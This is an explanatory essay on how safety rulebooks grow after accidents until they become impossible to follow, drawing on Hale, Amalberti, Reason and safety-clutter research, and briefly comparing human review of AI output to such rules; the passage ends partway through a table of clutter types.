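# Rules added after every failure: how safety rulebooks become impossible to follow, and whether human review of AI is going the same way

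## How an accident becomes a rule, and when rules cannot all be followed

Organisations that do dangerous work, such as airlines, railways, hospitals and chemical plants, rely on written safety rules. New staff learn some of these rules in training and look up the rest in manuals, which fill many volumes in the most hazardous plants. Many of the rules were written after a particular accident, when investigators had found out how it happened and the organisation wanted to prevent another. Organisations delete old rules far less often than they add new ones after failures, so the number of rules grows. This growth is called procedural inflation.

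Some researchers think procedural inflation ends in a rulebook that nobody can follow in full, so staff decide, mostly without saying so, which rules to follow. Others think detailed rules are a large part of why flying is so safe. The counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI) is the human-review requirement, a rule that a person must check or approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. Like other safety rules, it can be added after a failure, and it takes up someone's working time.

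### From an accident to a rule

In an invented example, a bus loses a wheel at low speed and a cyclist breaks a leg. The bus company's investigator finds that a fitter at the depot changed the wheel the night before, went to help a colleague halfway through, and came back but never tightened the last nuts. Nobody else looked at the wheel. The investigator recommends that a second fitter check the nuts after every wheel change. The depot's safety manager turns this into a rule that the second fitter must test each nut with a torque wrench and sign a form before the bus leaves. Every fitter attends a twenty-minute briefing and signs for it. Three months later an auditor pulls fifty wheel-change forms, finds a second signature on forty-nine of them, and marks the recommendation as closed.

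Everyone involved did their job well. But the second fitter's check takes about six minutes away from some other task, and nobody had to say which one. Nobody had to compare the new rule with the several hundred existing ones, either.

Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003), safety researchers at Delft University of Technology, observed that one of the first things an investigation team does is check whether anyone broke a safety rule. If someone did, the team has a person to hold responsible and an obvious thing to correct. If nobody did, the accident tends to look like a gap in the rules. According to *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011), the usual result is a new regulation that bans the specific behaviour that led to the accident. These new rules can be long. After American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, headquarters in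 Europe sent out new rules in documents "several inches thick", according to a history of the shootdown quoted in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003).

Hale and colleagues point out that officials usually estimate the costs and benefits of regulations one at a time, and seldom for the whole set. They also point to incentives, since a regulator is more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily. Their emphasis is unsurprising, as they wrote for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours lighter regulation, but an official review of English healthcare found something similar about costs. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Review finds safety recommendations system ‘untenable’* (2024) reports that most of the safety recommendations hospitals and clinics receive come without a costing. HSSIB, the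 national body that investigates safety failures in English healthcare and that published the review, warned that the number of recommendations can lead to no action at all, because an already stretched service has to understand, rank, pay for and carry out every one. Healthcare organisations are also reluctant to turn a recommendation down, even one from a body with no legal power to make it, according to a copy of the review among the exhibits of the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at an English hospital. Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work*, calls the large number of recommendations the "Abundance Problem" and puts it first in a list of eight problems.

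Some investigators do look at the existing rules. In January 2020, a mobile work platform ran into another on a closed stretch of railway at Rochford in Essex. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) recommended a review of who was responsible for what on such sites, and it wanted the railway to coordinate any changes so that staff would not confuse old rules with new ones, according to its *Recommendation Status Report* (2023). This guards against clashes between rules but doesn't address whether staff have time to follow them all.

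### Rules, violations and full compliance

Hale and colleagues use "rule" for any routine that anybody devises, including one worker's habits. For counting, it is better to define a rule more narrowly, as an instruction, check or sign-off that someone with authority over a job imposes on the people who do it. A post-incident rule is one added in response to a particular accident or failure, like the second signature at the bus depot.

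Rules differ in how much they leave open. "Drive safely" sets a goal and lets the driver decide how to meet it. "Everyone on this building site must wear an approved hard hat" prescribes an action. Most rules written after an incident prescribe actions, and Hale and colleagues argue that such rules multiply. It takes more of them to cover the same range of situations, and each one fails to fit more cases. An accident in one of those cases then leads to another rule.

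A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, though the word implies no bad intent. The fitter who forgot the last wheel nuts made a slip, but a fitter who signs for a colleague's wheel from across the workshop because the bus is due out in five minutes commits a violation.

Full compliance means following every rule that applies to a job, as written, in the time and with the staff available. A rulebook is unfollowable if full compliance is impossible, even if a person could follow each rule on its own. A sign-off is poor evidence of full compliance. Dekker describes airline mechanics who may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with a long list of faults, sometimes far from base and without the right part or tool. Their supervisors take a sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite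 the shortages.

### How a set of rules becomes impossible to follow

People may be unable to follow every rule because following them all would take too long, two of them conflict, or there are too many for anyone to know or find.

Time is the easiest of these to write down. Suppose $k$ rules apply to a worker during one shift. Let $t_i$ be the minutes it takes to follow rule $i$ properly once, $n_i$ the number of times it applies in the shift, and $T$ the minutes the worker has. Full compliance is impossible when

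$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i\, n_i > T$$

Work that no rule covers takes time as well, so in practice the limit arrives sooner than this. Now return to the bus depot, and to one fitter who services ten buses in a shift of 450 working minutes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Minutes each time | Times per shift | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect brakes and steering | 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Test lights, doors and emergency exits | 9 | 10 | 90 |
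| Check tyres and fluids and record the readings | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Lock the controls before going under a bus | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Write the handover record | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total before the accident** | | | **420** |
| Check a colleague's wheel nuts (new) | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Inspect battery terminals (new) | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total after both new rules** | | | **464** |

Before the wheel came off, the rules left the fitter half an hour to spare in a 450-minute shift. The wheel-nut check brought the total to 444 minutes, which still fit, so even a manager who checked it against the length of the shift would have been right to approve it. Then a battery caught fire, and a second investigation led to a two-minute inspection of the terminals on every bus. The total was now 14 minutes longer than the shift. It would be odd to blame the battery inspection alone, because it takes the least time of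 the seven rules and dropping any one of them would bring the total back under 450.

If the wheel changes and lock-outs stay as they are, the fitter can follow all seven rules on nine buses, which take 428 minutes. Under the original five rules, the fitter could service ten. The rules added after the two accidents have therefore reduced the depot's capacity by one bus per fitter per night, although nobody decided to reduce it. Management can hire more fitters, service fewer buses or remove a rule. If it does none of these, the fitter has to make up the fourteen minutes.

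Even a single rule can be impossible to follow. David Shirres, a retired railway engineer, describes one in Rail Engineer's *Do rules keep track workers safe?*. When the British railway closes a stretch of line for repairs, its Rule Book requires one person, the engineering supervisor, to authorise every movement of the machines that work on the track. Shirres reports that there are often too many movements for anyone to comply. He last worked on site in 2009, but current railway staff and suppliers who read a draft of the article agreed with it. After the Rochford collision, RSSB, the body that manages the Rule Book, told RAIB that the rule covered only movements to and from the spot where the work takes place, but four years later the text still covered all movements.

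Medical guidelines can require more time than doctors have. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (2009) calculated that a family doctor with an average list of patients would need 21.7 hours a day to treat acute illness and follow the guidelines on prevention and the ten most common chronic diseases. Doctors actually spent about eight hours a day on patient care. The comparison with safety rules is imperfect, because guidelines are advice and mostly come from research rather than accidents, and a doctor can hand some of the work to a nurse. But clinicians have also measured the effect. In *Guidelines should say how much extra time is needed for each patient*, Sharma, Varma and colleagues timed their own appointments after a new skin-cancer guideline introduced 46 recommendations. Visits that used to take 10 to 15 minutes took 31 on average, and the guideline did not suggest extra time or staff.

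Conflicting rules are a different problem, because having more time does not make it possible to follow them all. The depot might have one rule to keep the workshop doors shut while a bus is on the ramp, to keep out the wind, and another to keep them open while an engine is running, to let out fumes. Each rule is sensible, but a brake test requires a bus on the ramp with its engine running, so no fitter could obey both. Hale and colleagues note that such conflicts arise most often where several agencies regulate the same activity in detail. The English healthcare review also found recommendations that contradicted one another.

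Rules that overlap without contradicting each other can do similar damage. In RAIB's *Collision between mobile elevating work platforms, Rochford, Essex, 25 January 2020* (2020), the chief inspector blames "duplicated lines of control" for confusion about who was in charge of the machines. Rail Engineer traces the duplication to having two rule-writers. RSSB manages the Rule Book, while Network Rail, which owns the track, issues its own standards. Those standards create a supervisory post that does not appear in the Rule Book's handbooks on line closures. At Rochford, the person responsible for controlling the machines wrongly believed that the holder of this extra post was in charge of them.

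The volume of rules can also make them impossible to follow, because nobody can set out to follow a rule they have never heard of, though they may do what it requires by luck. Hale and colleagues counted at least 165,000 pages of federal regulations facing American businesses in 2011, and a firm has to work out which pages apply to it before it can set out to comply with them. Some Australian companies told a study that compliance took up to a quarter of their senior managers' time. A diligent person could in principle look everything up, but that takes time, so the inequality above often applies here too, with the hours of reading added to the left-hand side.

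### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial protest, staff turn up as usual but obey their employer's rules to the letter, and the organisation slows down or stops. Dekker takes such disputes as a sign that following the rules and getting the job done can be incompatible.

The best-known legal case came out of a British railway dispute in 1972. The unions told their members to follow the rulebook strictly and to refuse overtime and rest-day work. According to law professor Doorey's *The TTC and "Work to Rule"* (2011), one rule required drivers to "satisfy themselves that the engine is in proper order" before setting off. A driver could do this quickly or slowly, and when they all took their time, the trains fell far behind. Telephone technicians at Verizon in the United States did something similar. They normally often disregarded company rules to finish a job quickly, according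 to Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (2005), but during a contract dispute their union told them never to work from memory or use their own judgment.

*Do as I say, not as I do!*, by Railway Work, Life & Death, concludes that the early railway was to some degree "predicated upon rule-breaking". Staff took shortcuts because they could not keep to the timetable otherwise, so threatening to stop taking them was effective.

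The Court of Appeal saw the 1972 protest differently. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, it found that the railwaymen had broken their contracts. Lord Denning reasoned that the railway runs safely and efficiently when staff read the rules sensibly, and stops only when they read them unreasonably. The protesters had also ignored a rule that told them to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay. A reader of the historians' page raised much the same objection, and one of the historians accepted it.

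The objection is a good one, because people who want to stop the trains will pick the slowest reading of every rule. Their success does not prove that people who wanted the trains to run could not have followed every rule. The engineering supervisor's rule is better evidence on that point, since nobody there was protesting. A work-to-rule does show how much the ordinary pace of work depends on staff doing less than the text could require. Denning's remedy was to read the rules according to "the way they have been applied in practice", and on the railway, as at Verizon, that practice included departures from the rules.

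Researchers and managers disagree about why rulebooks reach this point and whether it is a problem. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, see the problem in industries that are already very safe, where rules keep accumulating after they have stopped making a visible difference. Others argue more broadly that every organisation, safe or not, builds up safety work that protects nobody. Defenders of detailed rules and strict compliance answer that the danger comes from departing from the rules, and they cite commercial aviation as a success of their approach. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, put monitoring and adapting existing rules at the centre of safety management, and people who share that view treat removing a rule as routine work, much like writing one.

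## Amalberti's argument about very safe industries

At the bus depot, two accidents and two sensible rules were enough to make the rulebook impossible to follow. René Amalberti, a French doctor and safety researcher, thinks the industries most at risk of this are those with hardly any accidents left. According to a 2018 interview, *Safety management in complex and dangerous systems*, he trained in psychiatry and studied pilots for the French air force. From 1993 to 1999 he headed human factors and flight safety at the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European countries agreed on common aviation rules. He later advised France's health-care accreditation agency, so he has first-hand experience of rule-making.

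Amalberti made the argument in three texts. In *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001), he questioned whether trying to eliminate every remaining breakdown and human error could make transport any safer once its risk of catastrophe was near one in ten million. In 2005, he and three other doctors applied the idea to hospitals in the article on five barriers. The fullest version is his short book *Navigating Safety* (2013).

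### Five barriers on the way to one in a million

Amalberti and colleagues rank activities by catastrophes per exposure, such as one flight or one anaesthetic. Himalayan climbing is among the most dangerous. Civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways are the safest, with less than one catastrophe per million exposures. Amalberti calls activities at about this level ultra-safe systems.

These exposures are quite different. In 2013 Amalberti put the nuclear risk at one premature death per million people who live beside a power station for five years, and the airline risk at one per million passengers. The 2005 article notes that accident statistics vary in quality, especially in health care, and recommends relying on the order of the industries more than on the exact values. This approach is reasonable for comparing mountaineering with airlines, but less so for activities that are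 close together on the scale.

A barrier, in the article's sense, is a feature that all the less safe activities have and all the safer ones lack. An industry has to give up that feature to become safer.

The first barrier is that nothing limits what people may attempt. A fishing skipper may stay at sea in a force 10 gale, and an emergency doctor, however tired, has to see every patient who arrives. Amalberti and colleagues stress that such people are often extremely good at their work. Climbers who have reached more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres are skilled, but their risk of death is above 1 in 30.

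The next issue is professional autonomy. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, a chapter of the 2013 book, Amalberti describes a surgeon who is running four hours late and finishes the day's operations without a mistake. The last patient returns to the ward at midnight or one in the morning, when fewer nurses are on duty to notice a complication. A safer surgeon would have considered the ward's night staffing and cancelled the last operation.

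The third barrier is the attitude of the craftsman, who offers work that differs from other people's. Patients ask for a surgeon by name, but airline passengers don't know or care who is flying, because one qualified pilot is much like another. Anaesthetists have become interchangeable in the same way. According to the article, the risk of a catastrophic death is close to one in a million under anaesthesia and nearer one in ten thousand in surgery. This comparison makes anaesthesia look safer relative to surgery than it is, because the anaesthesia figure covers only healthy patients.

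Up to this point, every gain in safety comes from more constraint and less autonomy. Aviation has accepted many such limits. An airline pilot may fly only certain types of aircraft and may not take off without a minimum list of working equipment, even if the pilot could manage. Passengers put up with the delays.

The fourth barrier appears once an industry is fairly safe. The remaining accidents bring lawsuits and headlines, so managers and professionals protect themselves by imposing precautions on other people, without much thought for the effects elsewhere. The main example is French blood transfusion. In the 1980s many patients caught HIV from donated blood because France had not introduced systematic testing in time. After the scandal, France added dozens of controls, and the risk of catching a virus from a transfusion fell steeply. But donors lost confidence, giving blood took longer,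 many doctors used less blood, and severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared, began to return.

Amalberti and colleagues cite sources for both the lower infection risk and the anaemia, so this is one of their better-documented examples. It shows that safety rules can do harm, but not that they can be useless, because the controls protected patients from infection. Someone with enough seniority needed to weigh the infections prevented against the transfusions patients missed.

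The fifth barrier is the accumulation of rules, and it is the only barrier where Amalberti and colleagues call for simplification. The table gives the levels of risk in the 2005 and 2013 texts, along with the remedies that Amalberti (2016) lists for each barrier in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*.

| Barrier | Level of risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on performance | Near 1 in 100 (2005); no better than 1 in 1,000 (2013) | Widen safety margins |
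| Excessive autonomy | No better than 1 in 10,000 | Become a team player |
| Craftsman's attitude | No better than 1 in 10,000 | Accept being interchangeable |
| Self-protection by managers and professionals | No figure; the industry is already safe | Executives accept the remaining risk |
| Accumulated rules | No figure; aviation was at about 1 in a million | Question past success and change strategy |

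The 2005 article holds that health care as a whole has yet to overcome even the first barrier, although a few branches, such as blood transfusion and anaesthesia for healthy patients, are nearly as safe as aviation. A hospital that cited Amalberti as a reason to scrap its surgical checklists would be misreading the argument.

### How the fifth barrier forms

The 2005 article deals with the fifth barrier in three paragraphs, and the 2013 chapter in less than one. Put in order, the reasoning in the two texts is this:

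1. Accidents become too rare to show which rules work.
2. The public, the press and the courts grow less tolerant of the accidents that remain.
3. Regulators and managers add rules without proof that they help.
4. Nobody withdraws the old rules.
5. The rules become difficult to apply, and some contradict others.
6. The people doing the work violate more of them.

The first step hardly needs a citation, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose that the airlines of some region make five million flights a year and have one catastrophe per million flights, or five a year on average. (These numbers are invented.) A new rule then prevents a tenth of them, which brings the average down to 4.5. Chance alone moves the yearly count up or down by about two, so one good year proves nothing. If the regulator compares $n$ years before the rule with $n$ years after it, and accidents happen independently,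 the expected difference is $0.5n$ accidents, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5n+4.5n}$. For the difference to reach two standard deviations,

$$0.5\,n \geq 2\sqrt{9.5\,n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 152$$

The regulator would need about 150 years of records from before the change and another 150 from after it, with everything else staying the same. In an activity with the same number of exposures but one catastrophe per thousand of them, one year before and one year after would be enough.

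Regulators need not wait for crashes, though. Amalberti himself describes how airlines check the flight recorder data from every flight and investigate abnormal values, and he holds up aviation as a model of incident reporting. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 article's remark that people in very safe systems forget to report. A better argument is that minor incidents can mislead. In the 2018 interview, he says that before an Air France jet crashed between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in 2009, crews had met the same fault, iced-up sensors, about 15 times. They had left the controls alone and flown on safely, and the manufacturer and the authorities concluded there was no risk of catastrophe.

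Amalberti and colleagues support their claim that public and legal pressure has grown with figures from a French medical insurer, which show the rate of official complaints by patients rising by almost half between 1999 and 2004. But these figures cover hospitals generally, which the article does not count as ultra-safe, so they can't show that safety caused the pressure. Haftka and Kim come closer to showing this. They examined new regulations and other responses to fatal accidents in American transport from 2002 to 2009, and found that spending on new rules was high relative to the number of deaths in commercial aviation and bus travel, the safest modes. Private cars and small private aircraft received less regulatory attention per death. This fits Amalberti's account, although a small number of deaths would by itself raise the ratio of spending to deaths.

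The best-known evidence is Amalberti and colleagues' claim that European aviation regulators were producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, while the accident rate had stayed at about one in a million for years. They give no source for either number. Amalberti had worked at the JAA and was well placed to know its output, but a reader can't tell how many of the 200 documents applied to any one pilot. They also compare European rules with a worldwide accident rate, and airline accident rates fell further after 2005.

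The article's other example is fire safety in French hospitals, where officials revised the regulations five times in eight years with little data on whether the changes helped. The article cites no source for this example either. A revision can remove requirements as well as add them, so five revisions show that the rules changed often but may not show that they grew.

Park's *How Safe Are the Australian Aviation Safety Regulations* (2022) gives better evidence of procedural inflation than Amalberti and colleagues, who mostly assert it. It reports that Australia's aviation safety regulations grew from about 550,000 words to 1.8 million in the two decades after 2001, or roughly 6 per cent a year. Word counts are a crude measure, since a longer rule may be clearer, but they account for deleted text, which a count of new documents does not.

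The 2005 article describes the system as "purely additive", with old rules never removed. It doesn't count how many rules were withdrawn, and its argument doesn't need "never", since a rulebook grows whenever more rules are added than removed. The article's explanation for why rules stay is more persuasive than its evidence that they do. If nobody knows which rules keep the accident rate down, an official who deletes one may remove a rule that mattered, and Hale and colleagues point out that regulators get blamed for that kind of mistake.

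The article also asserts, rather than shows, that the rules become difficult to apply, and it cites Amalberti's 2001 paper for contradictions between them. His most concrete example is about hospitals and comes from the later interview. In the 1980s, rules told staff to wash their hands with soap before touching each patient. Amalberti says this doubled their working time, so they washed after every second patient, or when their hands were dirty. Alcohol rubs, which are much quicker, later eased the problem. This is a good example of a rule that staff had no time to follow, but hospitals were nowhere near ultra-safe.

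The claim that violations increase has the least support. Amalberti and colleagues write that pilots violate more rules "in reaction to increasing legal pressure", but cite no survey, cockpit observation or flight data. In 2013 Amalberti wrote that violations can come to affect 40 to 50 per cent of procedures, but he was describing organisations under economic pressure, whether or not they were ultra-safe. In the same chapter he estimates that people have to improvise or work outside procedures in 2 to 5 per cent of situations in aviation and 55 per cent in medicine. These estimates have no source either. They are for situations and the 40 to 50 per cent is for procedures, so both could be right. Still, by his estimates, people keep to procedures most in aviation, the ultra-safe industry.

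### Reason's shrinking range of permitted actions

James Reason, a British psychologist who worked with Amalberti in the 1980s, gave a clearer account of why adding rules should lead to violations. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he described the habit of banning whatever action led to the latest accident, as Hale and colleagues also do. Each ban narrows what a worker may do, while the job stays the same. Eventually, workers can do the job within the rules only when conditions are ideal.

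One of his examples is about railway shunters, who couple wagons together. The rules forbade them to stand between wagons while a locomotive was pushing one set towards another. On some wagons, however, the coupling was too short to connect once the buffers had sprung back to full length. Shunters could connect it only at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed, so they had to be standing between the wagons already.

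A ban like this takes no time to obey, so adding up minutes, as for the fitter at the bus depot, would not reveal the problem. The shunters needed a longer coupling, and more staff would not have helped. Reason's mechanism can also operate at any level of safety, since it requires only a series of accidents and a habit of banning their causes. The shunters' case is a documented example for one rule. Reason inferred from how organisations write procedures that whole rulebooks permit less and less in this way, but he did not measure it.

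In the 2013 chapter, Amalberti also describes a feedback loop. When managers discover violations, they usually tighten the procedure or its enforcement. This widens the gap between the rules and the work, which leads to more violations. He advises managers never to respond this way, and to consider relaxing the rule.

### The life cycle and its "safety period"

By 2013 Amalberti had made the accumulation of rules part of a theory of how industries age. He draws on Thomas Hughes's studies of the electric power industry and proposes that every large technical system passes through three phases and then dies, usually after 30 to just over 100 years. Another technology then takes over to meet the same need.

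In the creative phase, a few inventors work on prototypes. Accidents are likely, but they mostly kill the inventors. A long "quality period" follows, in which companies standardise the product and correct its faults. Safety improves quickly as a by-product, and the courts are lenient. A company can plead that nobody knew enough to prevent the accident, and by the time of the trial it has often fixed the fault.

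The last phase is the "safety period". Technical progress slows, and regulators increasingly write rules in reaction to events. Companies set up safety departments alongside or in place of their quality departments. Accidents are now rare, but judges and the public no longer blame them on ignorance. They suspect the company knew about the danger and prioritised something else. Amalberti thinks this is why the pressure on an industry is greatest when its safety record is best. Eventually one heavily publicised accident ends the system, provided a replacement is more or less ready.

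His example of a complete cycle is passenger airship travel, which the *Hindenburg* disaster ended. He says that for the next twenty years scheduled aeroplanes were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins had been, but the public tolerated their crashes because the technology was new and improving fast. This suggests that public tolerance doesn't depend only on the accident rate.

He also gives examples of publicity driving safety spending late in a cycle. After a fire in the Mont Blanc road tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about 50 million euros on a few Alpine tunnels where accidents had previously killed very few people. Amalberti says this was more than the state spent on all other road safety in the same period, when more than 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads. In the early 2000s, after a few disastrous fires, France tightened the fire requirements for care homes.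 The homes paid for the work out of their general safety budgets, which left less for preventing the medical errors and infections that, by his account, harmed far more residents.

These cases illustrate the pressure, but they don't establish the life cycle. The only way Amalberti gives to date the start of a safety period is by the symptoms that the theory is meant to explain. His forecasts are easier to check. He expected satellite-guided aircraft to replace piloted ones in about 2030 to 2040, so it is too early to judge that forecast. He also thought that blood substitutes or cultured cells would soon replace donated blood, but thirteen years later hospitals still depend on donors.

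### What simplification would mean

Amalberti and colleagues recommend that a system at the fifth barrier eliminate "nonproductive regulations" and give clinicians more latitude, but both recommendations have problems.

The first half is hard to apply because the article's own premise is that nobody can tell which rules work. If 150 years of accident records could not show which rules were useful, they could not show which were useless either, and the article proposes no other test. Some rules are clearly bad, such as those that contradict each other or that nobody has time to follow. Anyone who removes one of the other rules is guessing, much as the person who added it was.

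Amalberti has since argued against latitude, at least for pilots. In the 2013 chapter, he says that safety comes partly from rules and partly from the skill of people who can handle surprises, and that industries gain safety from rules at the expense of safety from skill. In the mid-1990s, two Airbus A310s got into unusual positions that their crews did not know how to handle, and one crashed. Investigators pointed to a lack of practice in flying by hand. Amalberti writes that the aviation authorities refused to bring such training back because they had worked for years to get rid of "heroes" who departed from procedure.

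Amalberti thinks they were right. In the interview he estimates that letting pilots improvise again would return aviation to one accident in ten thousand, causing a hundred crashes for every one it prevented. He bases this on the record of earlier decades, when pilots had more freedom. But they also had worse engines and poorer navigation, so their freedom can't explain the whole difference in accident rates. Since he opposes improvising, he would seem to want an airline to simplify by shortening its rulebook, with pilots following it just as strictly.

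He was wrong when he said in that interview that the authorities would not train pilots to recover from a stall, the condition in which the Air France jet fell into the Atlantic. European regulators now require airline pilots to practise stall recovery, so their response to a crew who did not know what to do outside their procedures included a new rule.

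## The argument that every organisation accumulates useless safety work

Amalberti's account begins with industries where accidents have become rare, such as aviation. Another group of researchers thinks that rules and paperwork pile up in any organisation, whatever its safety record. Drew Rae, David Provan and Sidney Dekker developed much of this view at Griffith University in Australia, and Kristine Størkersen has studied the problem in Norway. In 2018 Rae, Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that are done in the name of safety but do not make the work safer.

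A cluttered rulebook can still be possible to follow. An office with ten pointless forms may have plenty of time to fill them in. The seven rules at the bus depot all had a sensible purpose, but following them took 14 minutes longer than the shift. Clutter also takes time, though. *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, quotes a participant who spends more than an hour and a half every morning on four forms. That much paperwork would have made full compliance impossible at the bus depot even before the wheel came off.

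### Duplication, generalisation and over-specification

Rae and colleagues named three ways organisations produce clutter. One is duplication, which means doing two things for the same purpose. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes a company whose drivers had to write down their route and rest stops before a journey and get a manager's signature. A couple of years later, the company installed tracking equipment that let an operations centre see every vehicle at any hour. The drivers were still filling in the form when Provan asked what it was for, and the company conceded that it probably no longer needed the form.

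Companies also duplicate safety documents that have stopped working. Australian builders write method statements, which list a job's hazards and the precautions against them. In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), an employers' representative said that some of these ran to 60 or 90 pages and that nobody read them. Companies kept the long statements and added a card on which workers assess the same hazards before starting the job.

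Generalisation means applying a rule beyond the jobs that need it. Some companies found that permits, which are written authorisations to start a dangerous job, seemed to work, so they began to require one for every job. According to Provan, workers then had five or ten times as many permits to complete. They got very quick at filling them in and stopped treating the risky fifth of their jobs differently from the rest. If he is right, the extra permits wasted time and made the useful ones less effective.

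Over-specification means describing a simple task in far too much detail. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) mention a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to an episode of their podcast The Safety of Work, gives the document's length as 28 pages.

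Provan runs a safety consultancy and picks his examples because they are absurd, so they are weak evidence of how common clutter is. They do make it plausible that clutter can build up even at a company without a good safety record, since a company can forget to cancel a form however often its vehicles crash.

### Why adding is easier than removing

Rae and colleagues also identified two reasons clutter builds up. Adding a safety activity is easier than removing one, and organisations have many occasions to add activities, such as incidents and audits, but few to remove them. A field leader told Raheemy and colleagues that after an accident, managers create new procedures without asking why the many existing ones failed. Another participant said everyone has to retake training they have already had.

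In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then a researcher at Griffith, compares the build-up of safety work to a ratchet. He says that in all the organisations his group studied, managers could add a safety activity without evidence but needed strong evidence to remove one. He thinks even attempts to simplify tend to backfire, because they make rules more general. If a company merges five specific rules into one general rule, for example, the new rule may cover jobs that none of the old ones did.

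Fear explains part of this. When Provan asks safety staff why they don't remove something they know is ineffective, about two-thirds say they might expose themselves or the company to legal liability. The rest worry that they might take away something that protects people. Provan thinks the legal worry is mostly misplaced, because a prosecutor can use a company's own procedure against it by showing that staff did not follow it. On that reasoning, a rulebook that is impossible to follow is a legal risk, since staff will always have skipped some rule.

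People may also fail to think of removing anything. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which volunteers had to make a Lego structure strong enough to carry a weight. Its roof rested on a single brick at one corner. Volunteers earned a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for each brick they added. The cheapest solution was to take out the single brick, so that the roof sat on the wide base below. Only 41 per cent of volunteers did this. When the instructions pointed out that removing bricks was free, 61 per cent did. The reminder didn't change the prices, so some of the people who added bricks had probably never considered removing one. The paper also reports that only 11 per cent of suggestions sent to a new university president involved getting rid of something.

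However, participants in the Lego experiments faced no legal risk for removing a brick. The people who answered Provan's question had already thought of removing a rule but were afraid to, so a reminder would do little for them. The experiments fit better with what happens straight after an accident, when an investigator looking for a recommendation thinks first of adding a check.

### Safety work and the safety of work

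Some safety activities continue even though everyone suspects that they prevent nothing. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain this by separating two ideas that are often confused. "Safety work" is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit or a risk assessment. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Safety work often affects the safety of work only indirectly. For example, a training session has to change what a worker knows, and that knowledge then has to change what the worker does.

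Injuries that did not happen are very hard to measure, so organisations point to their safety work instead. Rae and Provan even call safety work primarily a performance. Some of it is for people outside the company. For example, a builder may write a method statement because a client or an inspector will ask for it. Staff also perform for one another. In some companies, meetings open with a "safety moment", a short story about safety told by someone in the group. Rae told the inspectors that he had never met anyone who seriously believed this made people safer. He thinks it lets the group put safety first for five minutes before making decisions that compromise it.

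A form that is useless to the welder who fills it in can still be necessary to the company. Rae and Provan accept that a company which stopped doing safety work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might then be unable to carry on its business.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals concentrating on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on affirming its importance. The professionals found it harder to get physical changes made to the workplace, and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. A Griffith study of water-pipe crews, reported in Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, found that safety documents had little to do with keeping the crews safe. But the crews did highly repetitive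 work, and documents probably matter least to people who already know the job well.

Paperwork is an unreliable guide to what an activity does, as Provan's story about one mine shows. Workers there had to fill in a hazard card before each job, and the managers were sure the cards worked because people filled them in. Provan and the company went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the worker did the job anyway and went back to ticking the boxes.

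Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to abolish a similar card, which they thought was obvious clutter because it was in English and the workers did not speak English. But the supervisors did, and they were sitting down with ten or twelve workers at a time, asking each of them about the job and writing down the answers. Provan calls this the best conversation of its kind he had seen in 20 years.

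### Eleven types of clutter on building sites

Raheemy and colleagues define clutter as waste within a safety activity, so the same meeting can be useful in one company and cluttered in another, or useful for ten minutes and cluttered for the next twenty.

The researchers brought together 29 construction safety experts for three focus groups of about seven hours each. One researcher then spent roughly 200 hours on 11 active construction sites, following crews through whole shifts and talking to 26 people. A trial run had shown that workers found it hard to discuss "safety clutter" in the abstract, so the researcher asked about whatever they were doing at the time, such as what a form was for and how long it took.

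The resulting classification divides clutter into two forms. Conditional clutter is an otherwise useful activity with a fault that better design or timing could fix. Pure clutter has no value however well people carry it out, because it rests on a mistake or on circumstances that have changed. There are 11 types of clutter, grouped into three conditional families and one pure family.

| Form and family | Type | Example |
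|---|---|---|
| Conditional: excessive | Overcomplicated | An online hazard analysis takes 45 minutes, and many of its steps don't apply to the job |
| | Overdone | A permit needs signatures from four departments, only one of which has relevant oversight |
| | Repetitive | A crew holds three meetings from 6:25 and starts work at 9:25 |
| Conditional: irrelevant | Misguided | A welder attends training on other people's work |
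| | Misplaced | A crew holds its pre-job meeting in a trailer, long before the work and away from it |
| | Dead-end | A dozen near-miss reports arrive each week, too many for the recipient to read |
| Conditional: inaccessible | Unreachable | Workers can't open the reporting system because the site's internet connection is weak |
| | Noisy | Dozens of trivial boxes on a form distract from the serious risks |
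| | Buried | Lessons from past incidents sit in long files that staff give up searching |
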